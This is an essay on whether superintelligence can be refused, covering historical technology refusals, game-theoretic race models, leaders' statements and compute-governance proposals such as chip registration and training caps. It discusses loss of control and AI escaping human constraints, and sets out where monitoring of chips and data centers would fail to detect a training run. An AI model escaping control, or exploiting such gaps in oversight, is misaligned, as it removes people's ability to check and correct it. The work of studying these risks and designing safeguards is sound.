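Barnett and colleagues themselves choose nuclear weapons as the true test, and the most powerful states did build them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that just after the Second World War, great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, but the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed.

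Maas counts between 31 and 38 national nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden was able to build a bomb by the late 1950s, when most Swedes and leading members of the ruling Social Democrats favored one, but it formally gave up the program in 1968. Harrison thinks it did so because a small arsenal promised little deterrence and might have drawn the country into a war, the money was needed for the welfare state, and public opinion had turned against the bomb. He thinks grassroots protest made only a small difference, though he spent just a few hours on each of his cases.

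Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons that were already on its soil. It inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991, and its president wavered for a time about giving it up because he feared Russia. By 1995 the weapons had been removed with American money and technical help. Kazakhstan had never been able to launch them independently, so it gave up less than the size of the arsenal suggests.

These decisions kept the number of nuclear powers down to nine. That has been valuable, but a similar result would not satisfy people who want to prevent superintelligence altogether, because even one successful builder would be too many. The nuclear record is good evidence that a government can decline a very powerful technology, but it gives little reason to expect that all governments will.

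Governments tried to get every country to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, partly because the country's nuclear weapons already deterred its enemies and partly because cheap germ weapons would mostly help weaker enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

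The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the program until 1992. The United States went without biological weapons all that time despite the Soviet violations. Having nuclear weapons as a good substitute made biological weapons easier to refuse, but the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and still kept its biological program.

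Human cloning is the technology that societies have refused most completely. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. An opinion article in The Guardian points out that nobody has cloned a person, although it has been technically possible for more than a decade. A sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a person but never offered proof. No binding world treaty prohibits human cloning, and the United Nations adopted only a declaration in 2005. Grace finds it notable that very different countries became cautious about human genetics without any explicit agreement, even though altering people's genes might have made those countries more competitive.

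Barnett and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why societies have refused human cloning, because a clone needs about twenty years to grow up and few people want one. The refusal of heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations inherit, is harder for them to explain. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease would benefit as soon as a healthy child was born, and companies could charge them for the procedure.

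In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, the first known attempt to create gene-edited babies. The Chinese government charged him with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In the United States, it is illegal to edit an embryo to create a baby.

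In May 2025 three organizations of gene and cell therapy specialists called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of evidence that the method is safe, the lack of an ethical consensus, and the small number of uses at a time when other therapies are improving quickly. The last reason is the substitutes argument again, this time from people who work in the field.

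Investors were becoming interested anyway. NPR (2025) quoted a venture capital firm's co-founder who was considering whether to help build an embryo-editing company. In November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three organizations' position in response to companies that said the technology was ready. Two of the new companies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. A reporter told the broadcaster KQED that another, Preventive, was looking into working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where the practice is legal.

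The entrepreneur Cathy Tie makes the same kind of claim about edited babies that others make about AI. The title of Kleeman's (2026) profile of her, *‘There is no way to stop this’*, is a quotation. By September 2026 Tie's company, Origin Genomics, was testing its method on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Tie may turn out to be right, but the technique is not yet good enough to test the refusal fully. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a newer and more precise method, corrects some mutations in human embryos and creates others. If it became reliable, the strongest argument for the moratorium would disappear, and people could then see how much of the restraint had depended on the danger.

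Nuclear power fits the rule about substitutes better than any other case, but its substitutes were not as good as the rule requires. Coal smoke kills people, and AI Impacts estimates that some countries have lost thousands of lives a year, as well as billions of dollars, by avoiding nuclear plants. The refusal also reinforced itself, because choosing the alternatives helped make them look cheap today. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers learned less and costs stopped falling. In the United States, safety rules eventually raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.

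The most recent refusal concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. The immune systems of humans, animals and plants might fail to recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless there was convincing evidence that they would be safe. Some of these scientists had been working toward mirror life.

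The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism. So researchers have given up almost nothing by refusing to make the bacteria, and two years of refusal prove little about what will happen when someone is close to making them. Still, this is the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence, because researchers decided against mirror bacteria before anyone had made them or depended on them for income.

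### Whether the rule can fail

The rule proposed by Barnett and colleagues is largely right as a tendency. Societies found it easiest to refuse a technology when they had an alternative or little to gain soon, as with nuclear power, cloning and mirror life. But two cases count against treating the rule as a law without exceptions. For three decades there was no strep vaccine and nothing to take its place, and Sweden declined nuclear weapons, which the manifesto itself says have no equal.

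Vaccine trials during the Covid-19 pandemic are also hard to fit into this account. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have saved many thousands of lives and between billions and trillions of dollars. The gain would have come quickly, and later spending could not make up for the delay. But ethical rules and review boards impeded such trials, and the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the drug companies would have captured little of this value. That is a fair answer about Pfizer, but a weaker one about governments, which were paying for the pandemic and could have changed the rules.

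Drago complains that nothing could refute the manifesto. This complaint would apply to the rule if its defenders simply called every refused technology unimportant. But the manifesto gives reasons for its verdicts on nuclear power and cloning that don't depend on the outcome. It doesn't specify how large or how quick an advantage must be for the rule to apply, though, so the rule becomes circular in hard cases.

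A fair test of the rule would use what people expected of a technology before they decided. Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb would then count against the rule, because many of the country's leaders had thought the bomb worth having before they changed their minds. The rule leaves little room for such changes because it treats a technology's advantage as fixed, while governments act on an estimate that includes costs and dangers and can change through argument.

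For superintelligence, the estimate depends heavily on the chance of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a successful superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at minus 1,000. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building it is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below about 9%. Two governments that agree about the benefits could make opposite decisions if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%. Grace makes the same point less formally. A machine that would probably destroy its makers has no value to them, so they need no great self-denial to leave it unbuilt, just as people need none to avoid eating sand.

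Whether superintelligence is that dangerous is disputed, and the people building it evidently think the risk is worth taking. The premise of irresistible value therefore assumes both that the benefits are large and that the people in charge will keep believing the risk is small or manageable.

The other defence of the rule is that refusals don't last. The technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, whose book *The Coming Wave* Harrison discusses, points to the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, and to Japan, which shut itself off for almost 300 years. Suleyman writes that "none of it worked" in the end. Harrison replies that even a short pause in AI could be vital, which is a separate question from whether a refusal can last forever. Suleyman's examples support the claim that a technology will arrive eventually, but not that it will arrive by any particular date. They are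 also evidence that a society can hold out for several lifetimes, although both societies fell behind as a result.

### Building the substitute

If substitutes make refusal easier, people who want to prevent a technology can try to develop a substitute for it. Deliberately developing safer or protective technologies before dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a reasonable price. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power while they were still uncompetitive, and as manufacturers gained experience, costs fell until both could compete without that support.

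The fossil fuel example is a good correction to Barnett and colleagues, who treat substitutes as something a society either has or lacks, but it is a weaker example of refusal. The world still burns enormous amounts of coal, oil and gas, and the shift away from them has taken decades. Drago points out that industrialization came long before the worst effects of climate change, which left time to find an alternative, and AI may leave much less time.

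Drago's proposed substitute for fully automated AI includes systems that excel in one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial physicist, because human physicists could use better tools. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would turn this idea into law. It would restrict research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but would permit and encourage work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

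How well specialized tools can substitute for superintelligence depends on what the buyer wants. A hospital that needs to read scans loses little if the software cannot also write contracts. A government that wants new drugs might get many of them from specialized tools and the scientists who use them, although more slowly. But superintelligence attracts investors and generals because it could do nearly all intellectual work, including work nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and colleagues contrast a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with no one present. The use of a tool that needs a human operator cannot grow in that way, because the number of operators limits it.

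Narrow tools are therefore a partial substitute for superintelligence. They could provide many of the benefits that companies promise the public, but they are poorly suited to gaining the economic and military dominance that rivals might seek. People who refused superintelligence would also keep the general models they already have, because the weak thesis applies to those. They would give up the value that superintelligence would add to today's AI and better specialized tools. That added value may be vast, but it is smaller than the whole value of AI, which speakers usually count when they call AI irresistible.

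### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The historical record probably makes AI look easier to refuse than it is, in several respects. Technologies that governments and scientists abandoned often had a long and uncertain path to success, with nothing to sell along the way. Maas notes that AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each new model before the next one exists, so they can keep moving toward superintelligence without believing in it. Harrison observes that both of the best-known geoengineering experiments that protesters opposed were university projects, and that universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies with money already invested. He suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities led the research.

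A refusal of AI would also have to work far better than most earlier ones. AI Impacts points out that people who fear nuclear waste think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents half the plants achieves half its purpose. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a rule that stopped nine builders out of ten would fail. Refusal is harder still because AI models are easy to copy. Anyone who obtained the weights of a dangerous model could run it at once, whereas He Jiankui's skills did not spread when he went to prison.

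Earlier refusals could also take longer. Sweden debated whether to build nuclear weapons for about two decades. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to agree that restraint was necessary, for instance because companies had already automated AI research. Nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do once it is trained, so governments might notice only afterward that they had passed the critical point.

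Only its expected danger could make AI easier to refuse than the technologies in the table. The Soviet leaders who approved a germ weapons program expected it to kill other people, and the countries that gave up nuclear power were protecting themselves from accidents that would have been terrible but local. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm its makers too, so even a selfish government has a reason to hold back.

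But that reason only moves people who believe in the danger, and in the past people have mostly come to believe in such dangers after disasters. Harrison thinks the bombing of Hiroshima and the Fukushima reactor accident did much for the movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. A disaster with a superintelligence might leave no one able to learn from it. In that case, governments would have to refuse the technology based on arguments and smaller warnings. Biologists gave up mirror life on that basis, but they had very little to lose by it.

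## Whether rivalry forces every side to build

A government can believe that superintelligence would do the world more harm than good and still conclude that it has to build it. According to the rivalry premise, everyone able to build superintelligence will reason this way, because each fears that someone else will build it first.

The argument behind "if we don't build it, they will" is serious. If the first country with superintelligence could disable every other country's weapons, including nuclear missiles, a country that had held back would be at its rival's mercy. Holding back would not protect it from accidents either, since a superintelligence that escaped control in Shanghai would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped in San Francisco.

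This reasoning has influential supporters in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a proposed ban on superintelligence by pointing to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

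### How competition removes choices

The historian Roland compares a new technology to an open door and argues that people decide whether to walk through it (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, responded to this view in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

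Dafoe's mechanism resembles natural selection. Any group can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, pressure grows on the others until they adopt it too or lose their resources to the group that did. Governments can also imagine a defeat and act before it happens. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of airplanes.

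Japan is his main example. The Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and the skill eventually died out. Japan lived this way for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

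Japan's refusal evidently lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. But Perry could pressure Japan because the United States already had steamships. No country can threaten others with a superintelligence that nobody has built. Dafoe's mechanism explains very well why a technology spreads once someone has it. It explains the first adoption only if governments act on fear of a rival that doesn't have the technology yet, and in that case the result depends on what those governments believe. The mechanism also favors technologies that strengthen their users, and a superintelligence that escaped control would not strengthen its users.

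Dafoe claims less than the strong thesis requires. He accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. The pattern he describes appears over long stretches of history, and he notes that scholars who study individual decisions closely tend to conclude that people and their ideas made the difference. He also thinks that a great deal depends on the character of a few decision makers at pivotal moments, which is one of his reasons for working at DeepMind. A theory about long-run patterns can't settle whether a handful of governments will hold back until 2035.

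### A game between two countries

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument easier to test. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both build, each gets 5.

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if the other builds. So both build and get 5, although both would have got 6 if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes the real situation, the rivalry premise is correct unless someone changes the payoffs.

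But these payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that if either country builds, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and leaves both with −100 instead of their normal payoffs. Building alone is then worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is less than 6 when p is above about 3.6%. The table gives one country's average payoff at several levels of risk, assuming for now that the risk is the same whether one country builds or both do.

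| What happens | No risk | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It builds alone | 10 | 8.9 | 4.5 | −1 |
| It holds back and the other builds | 2 | 0.98 | −3.1 | −8.2 |
| Both build | 5 | 3.95 | −0.25 | −5.5 |

At a risk of 10%, a country that expects the other to hold back should also hold back, because 6 is better than −1. But if it expects the other to build, it should build too, because −5.5 is better than −8.2. It then faces the danger whether or not it builds, so it may as well compete for the prize. This is an assurance game, in which both countries prefer to hold back if they trust each other. It has two stable outcomes, one with no superintelligence and one with a race.

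How much trust they need depends on the risk. If the risk is 10%, a country is better off holding back if it sees at least a 28% chance that the other will too. If the risk is 5%, that chance must be at least 66%.

A second builder may also add to the danger, since either of two hurried projects could fail. In this version of the game, if one project carries a 10% risk and two together carry more than 12.6%, each country does best to hold back, whether or not its rival builds. Two independent projects with a 10% risk each would have a combined risk of 19%, well above that threshold.

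The numbers are invented, and the payoff for the country that falls behind matters most. A payoff of 2 means losing the race is unpleasant but bearable. If losing means conquest, and the payoff is −50 instead, holding back while the other country builds is worth −55 at a 10% risk. Each country would then need to be at least 88% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. A second builder would have to raise the risk to about 57% before holding back was the best choice whatever the other country did. So people who agree about the danger of superintelligence may still disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad it would be to come second.

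### What published models assume

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

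If nobody knows how skilled any team is, n teams each choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. When μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When two teams with e = 1 each know their own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

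Armstrong and colleagues give the teams in this model no option to stay out, so their results are about how carelessly teams build, not whether they build, even though people sometimes cite the model as proof that an AI race must end badly.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do give countries the option of not racing. They adopt the assumptions of people who favor a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

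If governments expect superintelligence to be a decisive weapon, a rival has reason to attack the data centers before the project succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. A machine able to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Pulling ahead before rivals could catch up would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time for safety work. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, which undermines the aim of defending democracy against China.

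Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but governments may hold neither. The concentration of power may also fail to deter leaders who expect to hold that power themselves. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational government would still build. In their example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change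 that choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% and let the United States check that China was complying.

Roussel and colleagues calculate when one kind of game becomes the other. In their model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and the winner of a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model also includes each country's capability, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The most important variable is how harmful a catastrophe would be, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

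For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to the benefit of winning, about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each should pause even if the other doesn't. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. People who think human extinction would be far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good will find the condition for pausing alone easy to meet.

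Unequal countries can end up worse off. A country with a comfortable lead may rationally pause, while the country behind sees its only chance and races. This possibility is a reason to worry about any proposal that the United States pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that proposed the ban, acknowledge that each country in their model moves only once and acts as a single rational person. They also define a pause narrowly. When both countries pause, one of them still wins in the end, but safely. The results therefore support delaying superintelligence to make it safe, but they are little evidence of whether countries could agree never to build it.

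### Why beliefs decide the game

Until a catastrophe happens, governments act on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is, not on how dangerous it actually is, and they may disagree about the danger.

Suppose one government puts the risk at 1% and the other puts it at 10%. As the table shows, the first prefers to build whether or not its rival does. The second would hold back if it trusted the first to do the same, but it can see that the first will build, so it builds too. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race the other would have avoided, unless the other thinks its own project would raise the risk above 12.6%.

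Experts' estimates lie on both sides of these thresholds, so governments can find expert support for either policy. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti answers the argument about China by pointing out that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, the Chinese can too. He is right that nothing about China's political system prevents its leaders from seeing the danger. But that doesn't mean they will see it, and Americans themselves still disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

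Agreement about the danger may not last either. If researchers made superintelligence much safer during a pause, and both governments came to put the risk at 3%, building alone would be worth 6.7 and holding back together only 6. The assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. A pause kept only out of fear would tend to end as soon as the fear declined, although the race that followed would be less dangerous.

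Beliefs can change, which matters for the rivalry premise because it has to hold under every course of action. One available course is to persuade the other government, or one's own, that the danger is real.

### What leaders have said and signed

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI scientists, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. They signed as individuals, so the statement binds no country or company.

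The heads of the AI companies have also moved toward supporting a slowdown, usually with conditions. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that a slower pace would be better, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. Within days, the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Ten weeks after the endorsements, METR still put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months, though ten weeks is too short to prove much.

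On December 6, Amodei rejected a pause by the United States alone. He said the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", but added "but we should try" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

Someone in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would make this offer, since both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but the one in a prisoner's dilemma intends to build whatever the other side does. The offer also carries little risk for someone who expects the other side to refuse. Amodei may well be sincere, but his words alone are not enough to tell which game his company or his country is in.

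China's government has not accepted a freeze, but some of its official language has changed. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month. The essay is not government policy, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger.

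President Trump has mostly talked about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. They also cite a September 2026 New York Times article whose headline gives his view that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. A leader with this view considers the risk low, and in the two-country game a low estimate of the risk leads a country to build.

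On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026).

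The closest thing to a negotiation on binding rules is about autonomous weapons, not superintelligence. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. At this speed, talks on superintelligence would probably finish too late if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as some people expect.

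A binding limit on superintelligence would have to specify what nobody may build, who checks, and what happens to a country that builds it anyway. None of these statements and agreements does so. They are evidence of what leaders believe, or want others to think they believe, but every signatory remains free to train a larger model.

### Disagreement, cheating and misreading

A defender of inevitability can accept the game theory and still argue that real governments will end up in the race, because they will disagree about the risk, cheat on agreements and misjudge each other. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks the Cold War treaties on nuclear weapons may have been easier to negotiate than a slowdown in AI would be.

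This answer has good support. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which even specialists measure badly. Two countries might each believe they are ahead, or each fear they are about to fall behind. According to research by Coe and Vaynman, which Katzke and Futerman cite, arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side often reveals the other's military secrets. Adding countries makes agreement even harder. If each of five countries has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five will is only 59%. For now fewer countries are competing, and Borretti argues that only the United States and China are in the race.

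Cheating is a weaker objection when governments believe in the danger. At a 10% risk, a country that secretly builds alone lowers its payoff from 6 to −1. Soviet leaders had a better reason to cheat on the germ weapons ban, since they expected to harm only their enemies. The governments most likely to cheat are those that think the risk is low, or that come under new leaders who do, so the problem is again largely disagreement about the risk. Inspections matter because no government can be sure what another believes.

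Misreading a rival can also start a race that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Wu's roadmap for Alibaba is some evidence against this view, but it is one company's plan. If they are right, American leaders who race because they assume China is racing may give China a reason to start. The prediction "they will build it anyway" would then come true partly because people acted on it.

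These difficulties make a race likely under present policies. Showing that a race is unavoidable would require evidence that governments keep building even when they agree about the danger and can check on each other. The clearest evidence would be a government that judged the risk of catastrophe to be high, was offered a freeze with inspections, and either refused the offer or secretly broke the freeze. Evidence against the premise would be a sacrifice that only an assurance game explains, such as two governments each halting a large training run on condition that the other did the same. No government has yet done either.

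A failed summit would be harder to interpret. American and Chinese leaders might refuse to sign because they thought superintelligence was safe enough and wanted its benefits, rather than because they feared each other. In that case, both governments could still change their minds and stop.

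## Whether the means of building superintelligence can be withheld

The unenforceability premise holds that even if the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop trying to build superintelligence, somebody would still build it, because no law or treaty could restrain everyone who wants to. This is plausible for anything people can make from information alone, since information is easy to copy. But training a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of equipment, which is much easier to find and withhold than information.

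### What a frontier training run needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes progress in frontier AI to compute, algorithms and data. A company also needs electricity, money and skilled people.

Algorithms are the hardest of these to withhold. Researchers have published many of them, and engineers who change jobs bring unpublished ones to their new employers. Data is also easy to copy, although some of it is expensive to produce. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks.

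Skilled people are scarce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, estimated for its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of one Amazon laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model. Governments could keep track of a group that small, but its members could move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

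Few besides governments and the largest companies can afford to try to build superintelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, while the figure for the whole of 2023 was $433 million.

AI chips are scarce, and large numbers of them are easy to detect. Engineers often count them in H100s, a widely used Nvidia model. According to the draft treaty, a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The draft describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be quite difficult below 100. *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. So a frontier training run currently needs a data center that a foreign government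 could probably find.

### From the design of a chip to the data center

Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Factories print the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. Workers then package the processor and memory together, test them and assemble them into servers.

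These shares come from the draft treaty and date from 2025. In August 2026 *The Closing Window* still described the supply chain as extremely concentrated and noted that new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, so a limit that China opposed would become harder to enforce over time.

Taiwan's position is delicate because China claims the island. The draft treaty cites the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

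Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. If the world had 10 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, somebody could still train a frontier model by bringing together the missing 100,000.

### How a limit on compute would work

The compute used in a training run depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they work and how long they run. A government that knows where the chips are can therefore estimate the largest run anyone could carry out. It can also prohibit training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP.

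The draft treaty and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set this out in detail. Aguirre's proposal would start with American rules and extend them by international agreement.

| | Aguirre | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Training reported or monitored above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Limit on running a model | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None for existing models |
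| Clusters of chips under special oversight | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s | Above the equivalent of 16 H100s |

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is 1,000 times MIRI's. Nobody had trained a model with that much compute when he wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute used for them has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so Aguirre's cap would stop the growth of the largest runs without undoing much of it. MIRI's cap is lower than the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120b. People could keep using that model but could not train another on the same scale. MIRI set its cap this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because it expects better methods to get more out of each operation.

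Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The rule on clusters therefore supports the rule on training, because anyone who kept to the cluster limit would need a long time to break the training rule.

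A company planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. At other times they would check that the chips were only running existing models. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting the chips run models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

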